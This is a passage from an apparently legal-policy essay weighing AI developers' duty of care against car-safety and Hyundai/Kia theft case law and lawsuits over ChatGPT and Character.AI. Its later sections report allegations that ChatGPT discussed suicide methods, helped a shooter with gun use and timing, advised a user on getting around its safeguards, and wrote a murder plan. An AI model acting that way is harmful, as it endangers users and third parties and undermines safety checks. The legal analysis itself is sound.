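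The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the federal car safety standards of the 1960s protected people inside cars, but that drivers took more risks and killed more people outside them, which cancelled the gain. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman had inferred drivers' behaviour from broad trends in published death figures.

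Later studies give little support to the idea that riskier driving completely offsets the benefits of safety features, but they disagree about whether it partly offsets them. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer to Peltzman's view. They found the offset important, though they could not measure it precisely. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, notes that most earlier tests found at least some offset but relied on aggregate figures, which cannot show how individual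 drivers behaved.

Seat belt laws offer a better test because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Cohen and Einav (2003) made this comparison for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They allowed for the possibility that people wear belts more where roads are dangerous, which would make belts look less useful than they are. They found that the laws reduced occupant deaths by 4 to 6 percent, and no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. But belts saved fewer lives than the federal government's estimates implied, so Kahane's total may be too high.

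*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a 2023 reassessment, reproduced the result and added 22 years of data. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the updated estimate as a 5 to 9 percent fall in occupant deaths under "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The standards saved many lives on balance, but Peltzman was right that regulators should check whether drivers change their behaviour.

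Peltzman argued that safety features lead drivers to take more risks. Malicious users of AI aren't trying to be careful in the first place, so a filter can't affect them in quite that way, but they can switch to another model. If a filter sends half of the would-be attackers to a competitor that has no filter, the developer's own records will greatly overstate how much harm the filter prevented.

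### Stopping the driver

Seat belts don't prevent dangerous driving, and courts and legislatures have been more hesitant to require carmakers to control the driver. One example is *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), which the Seventh Circuit decided a year after *Evans*. Michael Bigham had driven a Chevrolet Impala at about 115 miles per hour into the back of a car carrying Philip Schemel as a passenger. Schemel argued that no one needed a car that fast, that General Motors should have foreseen reckless driving, and that its advertising encouraged it. The majority held that a maker need not guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers".

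This case is closer to Dobbs's than Evans's or Larsen's is, because a user misused the product and hurt Schemel, a stranger. Kiley dissented again, arguing that traffic normally includes people like Bigham and that a jury should decide whether the car's speed and advertising, taken together, were reasonable. He accepted that General Motors might win, for example by showing that drivers needed reserve power to overtake. The decision is weak authority today because the majority relied on *Evans*, which the court later overruled. However, American car safety standards set no top speed.

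Under federal rules, many 1974 cars had an interlock that prevented them from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the interlock, and before the end of 1974 Congress had forbidden regulators to require it. Ten years later, New York became the first state to fine people for not wearing the belts that carmakers supplied, which left enforcement to the police.

To reduce drunk driving, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed the federal road safety agency to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and then prevent or limit driving. The technology must work without the driver having to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The Act cites an estimate that it could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. The Act set a deadline of November 2024 for a final rule. The agency asked for comments in January 2024 but missed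 the deadline, and it had still not proposed a rule at the start of 2026. Because carmakers get at least two years to comply once a rule is final, none has to install the technology in late 2026.

Accuracy is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose Americans start their cars 400 million times a day and the detector wrongly stops a sober driver once in every 10,000 starts. It would strand 40,000 sober people a day, some of them on the way to a hospital. A developer whose filter blocks innocent users has the same problem, although being refused an answer by a chatbot is usually less serious than being stranded.

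European law on speeding leaves more to the driver. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or map data and alerts drivers who exceed the limit. Depending on the car, the alert is a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or a gradual loss of power. The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the car next starts.

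Letting drivers override the system makes sense when it may misread a sign and when many people speed without noticing. A safeguard that he could override would not have stopped Pruitt, who knew exactly what he was doing with the car-park gate. If a chatbot had warned him that his code might injure someone and then let him continue, he would have learned only that the code was likely to work.

### Video calls and the speed filter

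Three lawsuits about phone software test how far a maker must go to prevent bad driving when it did not make the car. *Modisette v. Apple* (2018) arose from a crash in Texas on Christmas Eve 2014. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, hit the Modisette family's car, which had stopped in traffic, and killed their five-year-old daughter. The family argued that Apple should have equipped the phone with a feature it had patented, which locks a phone's functions while its user is driving. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care. It also held that the phone's design was not the legal cause of the crash, because the driver had chosen to make a video call at motorway speed.

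The other two cases concern Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed on a photo or video how fast the user was moving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in Wisconsin after their car reached 123 miles per hour, left the road and hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that the company knew this. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for content their users post, did not block the claim, because the parents objected to the app's design and not to anyone's message.

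In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a teenage driver in Georgia, allegedly using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles per hour, hit another car and badly injured its driver. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a designer must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks from its product, and that someone's deliberate misuse of the product does not remove this duty. Both courts decided only that the families' claims could continue past the objections in front of them, not that Snap was liable.

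FaceTime is useful to nearly everyone, and a phone cannot easily distinguish a driver from a passenger. The speed filter did little besides display the user's speed, and the families alleged that it gave young drivers a reason to go faster. Kiley had objected to much the same combination of design and encouragement in Schemel's case.

A general-purpose chatbot looks more like FaceTime than like the filter, which is a problem for Dobbs. Like the chatbot's developer, Apple had a precaution ready and did not use it. Her best answer is that FaceTime merely distracted a driver who meant no harm, while the chatbot wrote the code that moved the gate. The developer also knew of the danger from its own tests, and its unused filter would not have disabled the chatbot for innocent users, whereas a phone lock can disable a passenger's phone. Her case would be stronger if the developer had promoted the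 model for breaking into connected equipment.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The car cases support a duty of care by showing that a maker may not ignore a danger simply because someone else will set it off, and that courts can hold the maker responsible without excusing the driver. The added-injury rule also closely resembles uplift. If Pruitt could not have hurt anybody that evening without the chatbot, all of Dobbs's injury is added injury. If he would have attacked someone with a crowbar anyway, but the gate broke a leg where the crowbar would have left a bruise, the developer's contribution is the difference between the bruise and the broken leg.

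That second calculation is much less reliable than the equivalent for a car. Engineers can work out what a steering column would have done in a collision, because the collision is a physical event with a known speed and angle. What Pruitt would have done without the chatbot depends on his patience, other options and mood.

AI misuse also differs from most car crashes because it is deliberate. A roof pillar that survives one kind of rollover will survive the next rollover of that kind, but malicious users adapt, so a filter that stops 95 percent of their attempts in March may stop far fewer by June. Reasonable care therefore requires a developer to watch for new methods of attack and respond to them, whereas a carmaker can do most of its work before the sale. Deliberate crime involving cars is a closer comparison, and the thefts of Kias and Hyundais are the best-known recent example.

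Cars also have one main use, so a regulator can decide that a car should protect a belted adult in a frontal crash, build a dummy and a barrier, and test every model the same way. A chatbot may help with homework in one conversation and a hospital's software in the next, and the same request for code can come from a gate installer or from Pruitt. No single test covers all of this, so requirements for AI will probably have to name particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or depend on what each developer finds in its own tests.

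Developers will have less commercial incentive to add safety features than carmakers did, because seat belts mostly protect the people who buy the car, while a filter on a chatbot mostly protects strangers like Dobbs.

The largest difference between cars and AI may be in the evidence on safety measures. Kahane could draw on a census of fatal crashes going back to 1975 and on separate evaluations of nearly every life-saving device. Even with good crash data, economists argued for decades over how much the standards had achieved. Nobody has a comparable count of injuries from AI misuse, so a developer can report how many requests its filter blocked but not how many people it kept from harm. Researchers may also have less time to collect such data, because a developer may replace a model within months, while car models stay on the road for years.

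## Stolen Kias and Hyundais

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting unless a chip in the key matches one in the car. In 2020 a way of stealing these cars spread on social media. Thefts of Hyundai and Kia models rose by more than 1,000 percent between early 2020 and the first half of 2023, according to KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia's new anti-theft software*.

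Some of the thieves hurt people. Fortune (2025) mentions a woman whose mother died when a stolen Kia crashed into her parents' vehicle. The mother's position resembles Dobbs's, because a stranger misused a product whose maker had left out a precaution that might have prevented the harm.

### A precaution most rivals used

Immobilisers were standard on 92 percent of other brands' models in 2011 but on only 17 percent of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. HLDI (2021), IIHS's sister organisation for insurance data, reported that the two companies' share rose quickly after 2015 and reached 78 percent for 2021 models. The same models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures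 Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, so Hyundai and Kia clearly knew how to fit them.

This makes carelessness easier to argue than in the 1932 tugboat case, where most other tugs also lacked the radio. There was also early evidence that immobilisers work. In 1996 HLDI compared the 1993 and 1994 models of several General Motors vehicles and found that theft losses fell significantly after the company added immobilisers. Successive models of a car are usually similar, so the immobilisers are the most likely explanation.

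In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free anti-theft software update for some of the older cars. HLDI (2024) found that theft claims, which include stolen parts and belongings, were 53 percent less frequent for cars with the update than for cars without it. Claims for theft of the whole car were 64 percent less frequent. Vandalism claims rose, probably because thieves damaged updated cars in failed attempts to steal them.

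A comparison like this can overstate the benefit if thieves who fail with one car take another. Suppose a town has 1,000 updated cars and 1,000 others, and thieves would have stolen ten from each group. If they fail with four of the updated cars and take four more of the others instead, they steal six updated cars and 14 others. The updated cars are stolen 57 percent less often than the others, but the town still loses 20 cars. This is a reason to require every maker to take a precaution, which a lawsuit against one maker cannot do.

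The update also reached only some of the cars. KTVZ reported that just over 2 million had received it, while insurers said that 14.3 million cars lacked anti-theft devices. Updated cars could still be stolen, and one owner said thieves had taken his car nine times, seven of them after a software fix.

### The cost of leaving it out

Several hundred insurers sued Hyundai and Kia for more than $1 billion, the amount the insurers said they owed customers whose cars had been stolen or damaged by thieves, according to Carrier Management (2023). Spread over 14.3 million cars, that is about $70 a car. If immobilisers would have prevented half of these losses, the Hand formula would have required the companies to fit them at any price up to about $35 a car. Counting injuries, police time and uninsured losses would raise that limit.

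But the formula depends on the harm a company could expect when it made its decision. Thefts surged only after 2020, when the oldest of the cars were about nine years old, and in 2011 the companies might reasonably have predicted much smaller losses. This defence is weaker for later models and weakest after December 2021, when HLDI published figures showing that thefts were rising. The companies began offering the software update 14 months later. A frontier developer could likewise be blameless for a weakness that nobody foresaw at release, but careless if it did not fix the weakness after users began exploiting it.

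### What the companies settled

James Selna, a federal judge in California, oversees a large group of the lawsuits. In October 2024 he approved a $145 million settlement with car owners, according to Law360's *In Re*, a list of developments in the litigation. Two objectors argued on appeal that the settlement paid some people too little, including owners whose cars had not been stolen. The appeals court ruled on two appeals against the settlement in January 2026 and later denied one objector a rehearing, according to documents listed by Mealey's.

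More than 30 states reached their own settlement with Hyundai and Kia in December 2025. The companies agreed to fit all the affected cars with a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition. They estimated that this could cost more than $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). Owners who already had the software update can also get the sleeve, and the companies agreed to compensate some owners whose cars thieves had damaged. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, accused the companies of putting "their profits ahead of people's safety", but the settlement meant no court had to decide whether he was right.

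Cities also sued over the cost of the thefts to their police and emergency services. The suits were slow and burdensome for both sides. Columbia Gorge News reports that in 2025 the judge held five cities, including Buffalo and Milwaukee, in contempt for refusing to give the companies information. *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quotes a local television report that Kansas City authorised a settlement in September 2026, part of a wider national agreement. The city plans to put the money into its Violence Prevention Fund but did not disclose the amount.

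Because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, the settlements do not establish that Hyundai and Kia were negligent.

### What the courts decided

The cities' claims are the most useful for Dobbs's case because the cities, like her, complained of harm that strangers had done with the product. Hyundai and Kia argued in their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint* (2023) that the thieves' crimes were superseding causes "as a matter of law", so the judge should end the case before trial. They also argued that federal rules let carmakers choose their own anti-theft technology and therefore blocked the claims.

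Selna rejected the argument about federal rules and let the cities' negligence claims under New York, Ohio and Wisconsin law continue. The thieves' crimes did not defeat those claims at the outset, although a jury might still have treated the crimes as superseding causes. In November 2023, he found that the insurers had adequately alleged in their case that the thefts were foreseeable. He also rejected the argument that insurers should not recover because they had collected premiums for insuring against theft.

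The companies appealed in the cities' case on the question of duty. They argued that they had no special relationship with the cities, such as a jailer has with a prisoner, and so had no duty to protect them from criminals. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two votes to one for the Wisconsin and Ohio claims.

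Under Wisconsin law, everyone owes "a duty to the world at large" to take ordinary care against foreseeable harm. A special relationship matters only when someone claims a heightened duty. For Ohio, the majority relied on a 2002 case in which the state's supreme court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence. It reasoned that a maker's duty to design and distribute its product with reasonable care differs from a duty to protect people from criminals.

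That distinction would help Dobbs, who claims only that the developer should have released its own model with the filter on, not that it should have controlled Pruitt. But the ruling has limited authority, because the judges assumed that the cities' allegations were true, did not decide whether the companies had been careless, and issued a decision that does not set a precedent.

About a week before the appeal ruling, Selna had also held that a state products liability statute barred negligence claims by five Ohio cities. He dismissed their public nuisance claims, which alleged interference with rights shared by the public, such as public safety, but allowed the cities to revise and refile. The appeals court ruled only on whether the companies owed a duty, so its decision did not settle whether the statute barred the claims.

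New York law was less clear, so the appeals judges asked the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, whether the companies owed the New York cities a duty of reasonable care. The court agreed to consider the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025), but the case settled in April 2026, apparently before the court answered.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged the New York court to reject any duty to guard against other people's crimes "based solely on foreseeability" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since a maker of kitchen knives can foresee that someone will use one in a stabbing. Under Wisconsin's approach, the knife maker should still win, because no reasonable change to the knife would prevent stabbings, so the maker was not careless. But it might have to pay for a long lawsuit first. A rule that denies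 any duty would spare the knife maker that expense, but it would also protect a carmaker that left out a cheap and effective immobiliser.

### The federal standard

The companies' strongest defence may be that no federal rule required an immobiliser. An immobiliser meets the minimum requirements of the federal standard on theft protection, but carmakers can also meet them in other ways. Judge Bade, who dissented in the cities' appeal, would have dismissed the negligence claims for this reason. She compared them with the claim about a missing airbag that the Supreme Court blocked in *Geier*. When regulators issued the theft standard in 1968, they wrote that they had framed it "to permit as many specific devices as possible", because they did not want to discourage new technology. Bade thought that a state could not use negligence law to take away carmakers' choice of device.

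The cities answered that they wanted immobilisers "or an equivalent anti-theft device", which would leave carmakers some choice. Bade was unconvinced, because their complaint mentioned equivalent technology only four times in 543 paragraphs. The other two judges did not address the federal argument, because Selna had referred only the question of duty to the appeals court. His ruling against the companies on the federal argument therefore stood, but the appeals court had not endorsed it.

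The cities' answer makes sense as safety policy, because regulators can let carmakers choose among effective devices while ruling out ineffective ones. But the answer is harder to reconcile with a complaint that was mostly about immobilisers. A person suing an AI developer could avoid this difficulty by alleging that the developer failed to use any effective safeguard and citing the missing filter as one example.

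### The insurers' trial and the parent companies

The insurers' claims got closer to a verdict. The court chose a claim by State Automobile Mutual Insurance against Hyundai's American company as a test case, and Hyundai asked Selna in April 2026 to decide it without a trial. The calendar of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) lists the second day of a jury trial in the litigation for 13 May.

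In September 2026 the appeals court also revived claims by about 200 insurers against the South Korean parent companies, which Selna had dismissed in 2024 because he thought his court lacked jurisdiction over them. Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* that the parents' shipping records listed them as the shippers and that most of the cars arrived through Californian ports. The judges also considered that the parents had sold the cars without immobilisers in the United States but made them standard on the same models in Canada. They left one part of the jurisdiction test for Selna to decide. The ruling concerns where the insurers may sue, so it does not make the parents liable for the thefts.

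### Thieves, social media and the makers

Hyundai and Kia have also pointed to other people's role in the thefts. After the states' settlement, Hyundai described its security work as a response to "a method of theft popularized on social media", according to Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia to spend millions fixing anti-theft technology*. Kia said it was eager to work with officials against criminal car theft.

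The carmakers are right that the thieves chose to steal and that social media made the problem much worse. But the method was useful to thieves because the cars lacked a device that most other cars had. The thieves remain criminally liable whatever the carmakers owe.

Dobbs has a stronger case than the cities in some respects. She suffered a physical injury, whereas the cities sued largely over public spending. The chatbot also wrote the code for the attack, while the carmakers did not teach anyone how to steal a car.

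Her case is weaker on the burden of the precaution. An immobiliser checks whether the driver has the right key, so it rarely inconveniences honest drivers. A filter has no equivalent way to check who is asking, so it will sometimes refuse a genuine gate installer.

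## Lawsuits over violence and self-harm involving ChatGPT

Some families suing AI developers had a relative who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Other plaintiffs are in Dobbs's position, because a chatbot user attacked them or killed someone close to them. When a user's family sues, the developer can argue that the user broke its terms and misused the product. A stranger never accepted any terms, so the developer has to argue that it owed the stranger no duty or that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

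### Harm to the user

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. She also sued Google, which she said had contributed technology to the app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue.

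Character Technologies argued that it owed no duty because it had no special relationship with Sewell, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway instead based the duty on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions against it. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created such a risk.

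In the same ruling, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas that the characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution might have protected.

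The defendants settled in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case ended before a jury heard Garcia's evidence or an appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of misuse more directly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

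OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

One weakness of the misuse defence is that a company that forbids a use in its terms has foreseen that use, and makers generally have to guard against foreseeable misuse. The defence could still reduce the damages, since California lets juries compare the fault of the person who died with the company's. OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended getting help may strengthen its case more than the terms do, because that evidence concerns the company's own precautions.

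### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a manager for a catering company. In May 2026 his widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner. Ikner pleaded not guilty to murder.

According to the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified guns from photographs he uploaded, explained how to operate them, and told him how many victims a shooting would need to attract national coverage and when the student union was busiest. The shooting began within the hours ChatGPT had given. That day, Ikner allegedly asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and OpenAI's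 systems did not send the conversation to a human reviewer.

Joshi argues that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care to anyone its product foreseeably endangered. She also argues that OpenAI took on a special duty to the public when it adopted a mission to benefit "all of humanity". This second argument is weak because, although courts can hold a company to a protective task it has begun, such as guarding a building, a mission statement is rarely specific enough to count as taking on such a task.

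Joshi proposes safer designs that include filters, software that assesses a user's intentions, and automatic referral of alarming conversations to staff. The most important is a memory that would let the system assess a user's messages together. A question about the busiest time at a student union is harmless from almost anybody, but Joshi argues that it was not harmless from someone who had also asked about guns, massacres and fame.

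OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged harm (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). This is an argument about uplift. A student at the university could easily have guessed that the union was busy at lunchtime, and many websites explain how to load a shotgun. If ChatGPT supplied only facts like these, Joshi would struggle to show that her husband would have lived had the gunman not used it.

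She therefore needs another explanation, either that ChatGPT's friendliness encouraged Ikner to act or that a better system would have detected the danger in time for somebody to intervene. The complaint alleges the encouragement, but such an effect on anybody's state of mind is difficult to prove.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, and argues that the law does not apply because ChatGPT writes its own answers. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents got past Section 230 by suing over the app's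 design. Conway's ruling in Garcia's case would help Joshi argue that OpenAI had a duty, since it applied Florida law and required no special relationship. However, the ruling came from a different federal district and does not bind the judge in Joshi's case.

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, filed a separate suit in August 2026, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

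### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI cannot plead ignorance as easily in the lawsuits over the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself.

OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, and banned it. Staff discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided not to. OpenAI later said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second account.

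In a suit filed in September 2026, British Columbia's government alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Victims and their families have also brought dozens of claims.

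After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter in late February 2026 that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without stating a target, a method and a date. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also said it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Altman has since apologised publicly, but the province claims that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

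The new rules suggest that a lower threshold was feasible, but they do not prove that the old ones were careless. American courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make such improvements.

OpenAI's first argument, in September 2026, was that the federal court in California should dismiss the cases because British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge events there. The location could affect the result, because the Supreme Court of Canada was cautious about liability for other people's wrongs in *Childs v. Desormeaux*, the case about the party hosts, and Canadian law caps damages for an injured person's pain and suffering.

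OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to tell the police. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

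Those refusals help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked. But they may also help the plaintiffs, who can ask why so many refusals did not draw more attention to the user. The answer will depend partly on how many refusals came before the ban and whether any employee saw those that came after it.

The plaintiffs also allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. OpenAI replies that Van Rootselaar complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If that is right, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT contributed little to the attack. The drop in use would be a weaker defense against the claim about the police, which concerns what the company already knew in June.

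On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. She allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

The victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, which is harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their services and failing to remove those users. The case concerned a federal statute, but the Court drew on general principles of tort law and required conscious participation in the wrongdoing. OpenAI's decision to ban Van Rootselaar does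 not suggest that anyone at the company wanted the attack to succeed.

### The duty to warn

The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

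The court made an exception to the usual rule that people have no duty to stop someone else from harming a third person, because therapists have a special relationship with their patients. It held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

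Later law narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and did so after the county released him. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A California statute now limits a therapist's liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Other states have their own rules, and a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991.

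People confide in ChatGPT, as they would in a therapist, about things they tell nobody else. OpenAI can read those conversations and employs people to assess the alarming ones. But OpenAI has not agreed to treat anybody, and most of its users are asking about recipes, spreadsheets or homework. A therapist meets a patient repeatedly, is trained to judge whether a threat is real, and can often start the process of having a dangerous patient committed. OpenAI can close an account, but when it closed Van Rootselaar's, she opened another.

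It would be hard to argue that OpenAI has a special relationship with all of its users. The argument is much stronger for a particular person once employees have read that person's messages and judged them dangerous enough to justify a ban. By then, the company knows about a specific person, as Poddar's psychologist did, and can make a telephone call with little effort. Even so, *Tarasoff* may not help the plaintiffs. If Van Rootselaar described violence without indicating a target, a California therapist who heard the same things would probably have had no duty to warn either.

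A duty that begins when employees read a conversation would also give developers a reason to read fewer conversations. Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have looked for danger avoids this problem but would impose a much broader duty.

A suit filed in November 2026 might fit *Tarasoff* better. It alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If the allegation is true, the intended victim was easy to identify from the conversation. But the claim hardly needs a duty to warn, because it rests on the murder plan that ChatGPT allegedly wrote rather than on the company's failure to call the police.

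That difference may decide many of these cases. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that being able to foresee a crime does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A plaintiff needs a special relationship or another recognised basis for a duty, such as the defendant having helped create the danger. In the Hyundai and Kia litigation, the Ninth Circuit similarly distinguished designing a car with care from protecting people from thieves.

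The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could therefore lose their claim that OpenAI should have called the police and still have a claim about the product. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that is true, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI released a defective product, but they would still have to prove that the advice contributed to the shooting.

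### The cost of reporting users

A duty to warn would require developers to report some people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many users describe violence because they write fiction, play games, study history or are angry and want to talk about it. A police visit can frighten them, get them fired or, if they are armed or mentally ill, end in a shooting. One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* worried that patients would stop confiding in therapists. Potentially dangerous people might likewise stop talking to a chatbot that could have steered them towards help.

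Serious violence is so rare that even an accurate system would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 600 of 1.2 billion users will commit serious violence within a year, and software flags 90 percent of them along with one in every 10,000 harmless users. Human reviewers then report 90 percent of the dangerous people they see and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
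|---|---|---|
| All users | 600 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by software | 540 | 120,000 |
| Reported to the police | 486 | 1,200 |

About seven in ten reports would concern someone harmless. That might be tolerable if the police handled the reports gently, but employees would also have read the private conversations of about 120,000 harmless people. Suppose the developer lowers its threshold for reporting, so that reviewers report 95 percent of the dangerous users and 5 percent of the harmless ones. They would report 27 more dangerous people and 4,800 more harmless ones, or about 178 harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

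These figures are invented, and real reviewers may do better or much worse. Still, the example shows why a court should be wary of inferring from one terrible case that a developer's threshold was too high. The court would know what Van Rootselaar did, but the employees who read her messages in June 2025 had to compare them with messages from many people who never became violent.

A report also prevents harm only if the police can act on it. Police in British Columbia had already visited Van Rootselaar's home over her mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have given them enough evidence to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

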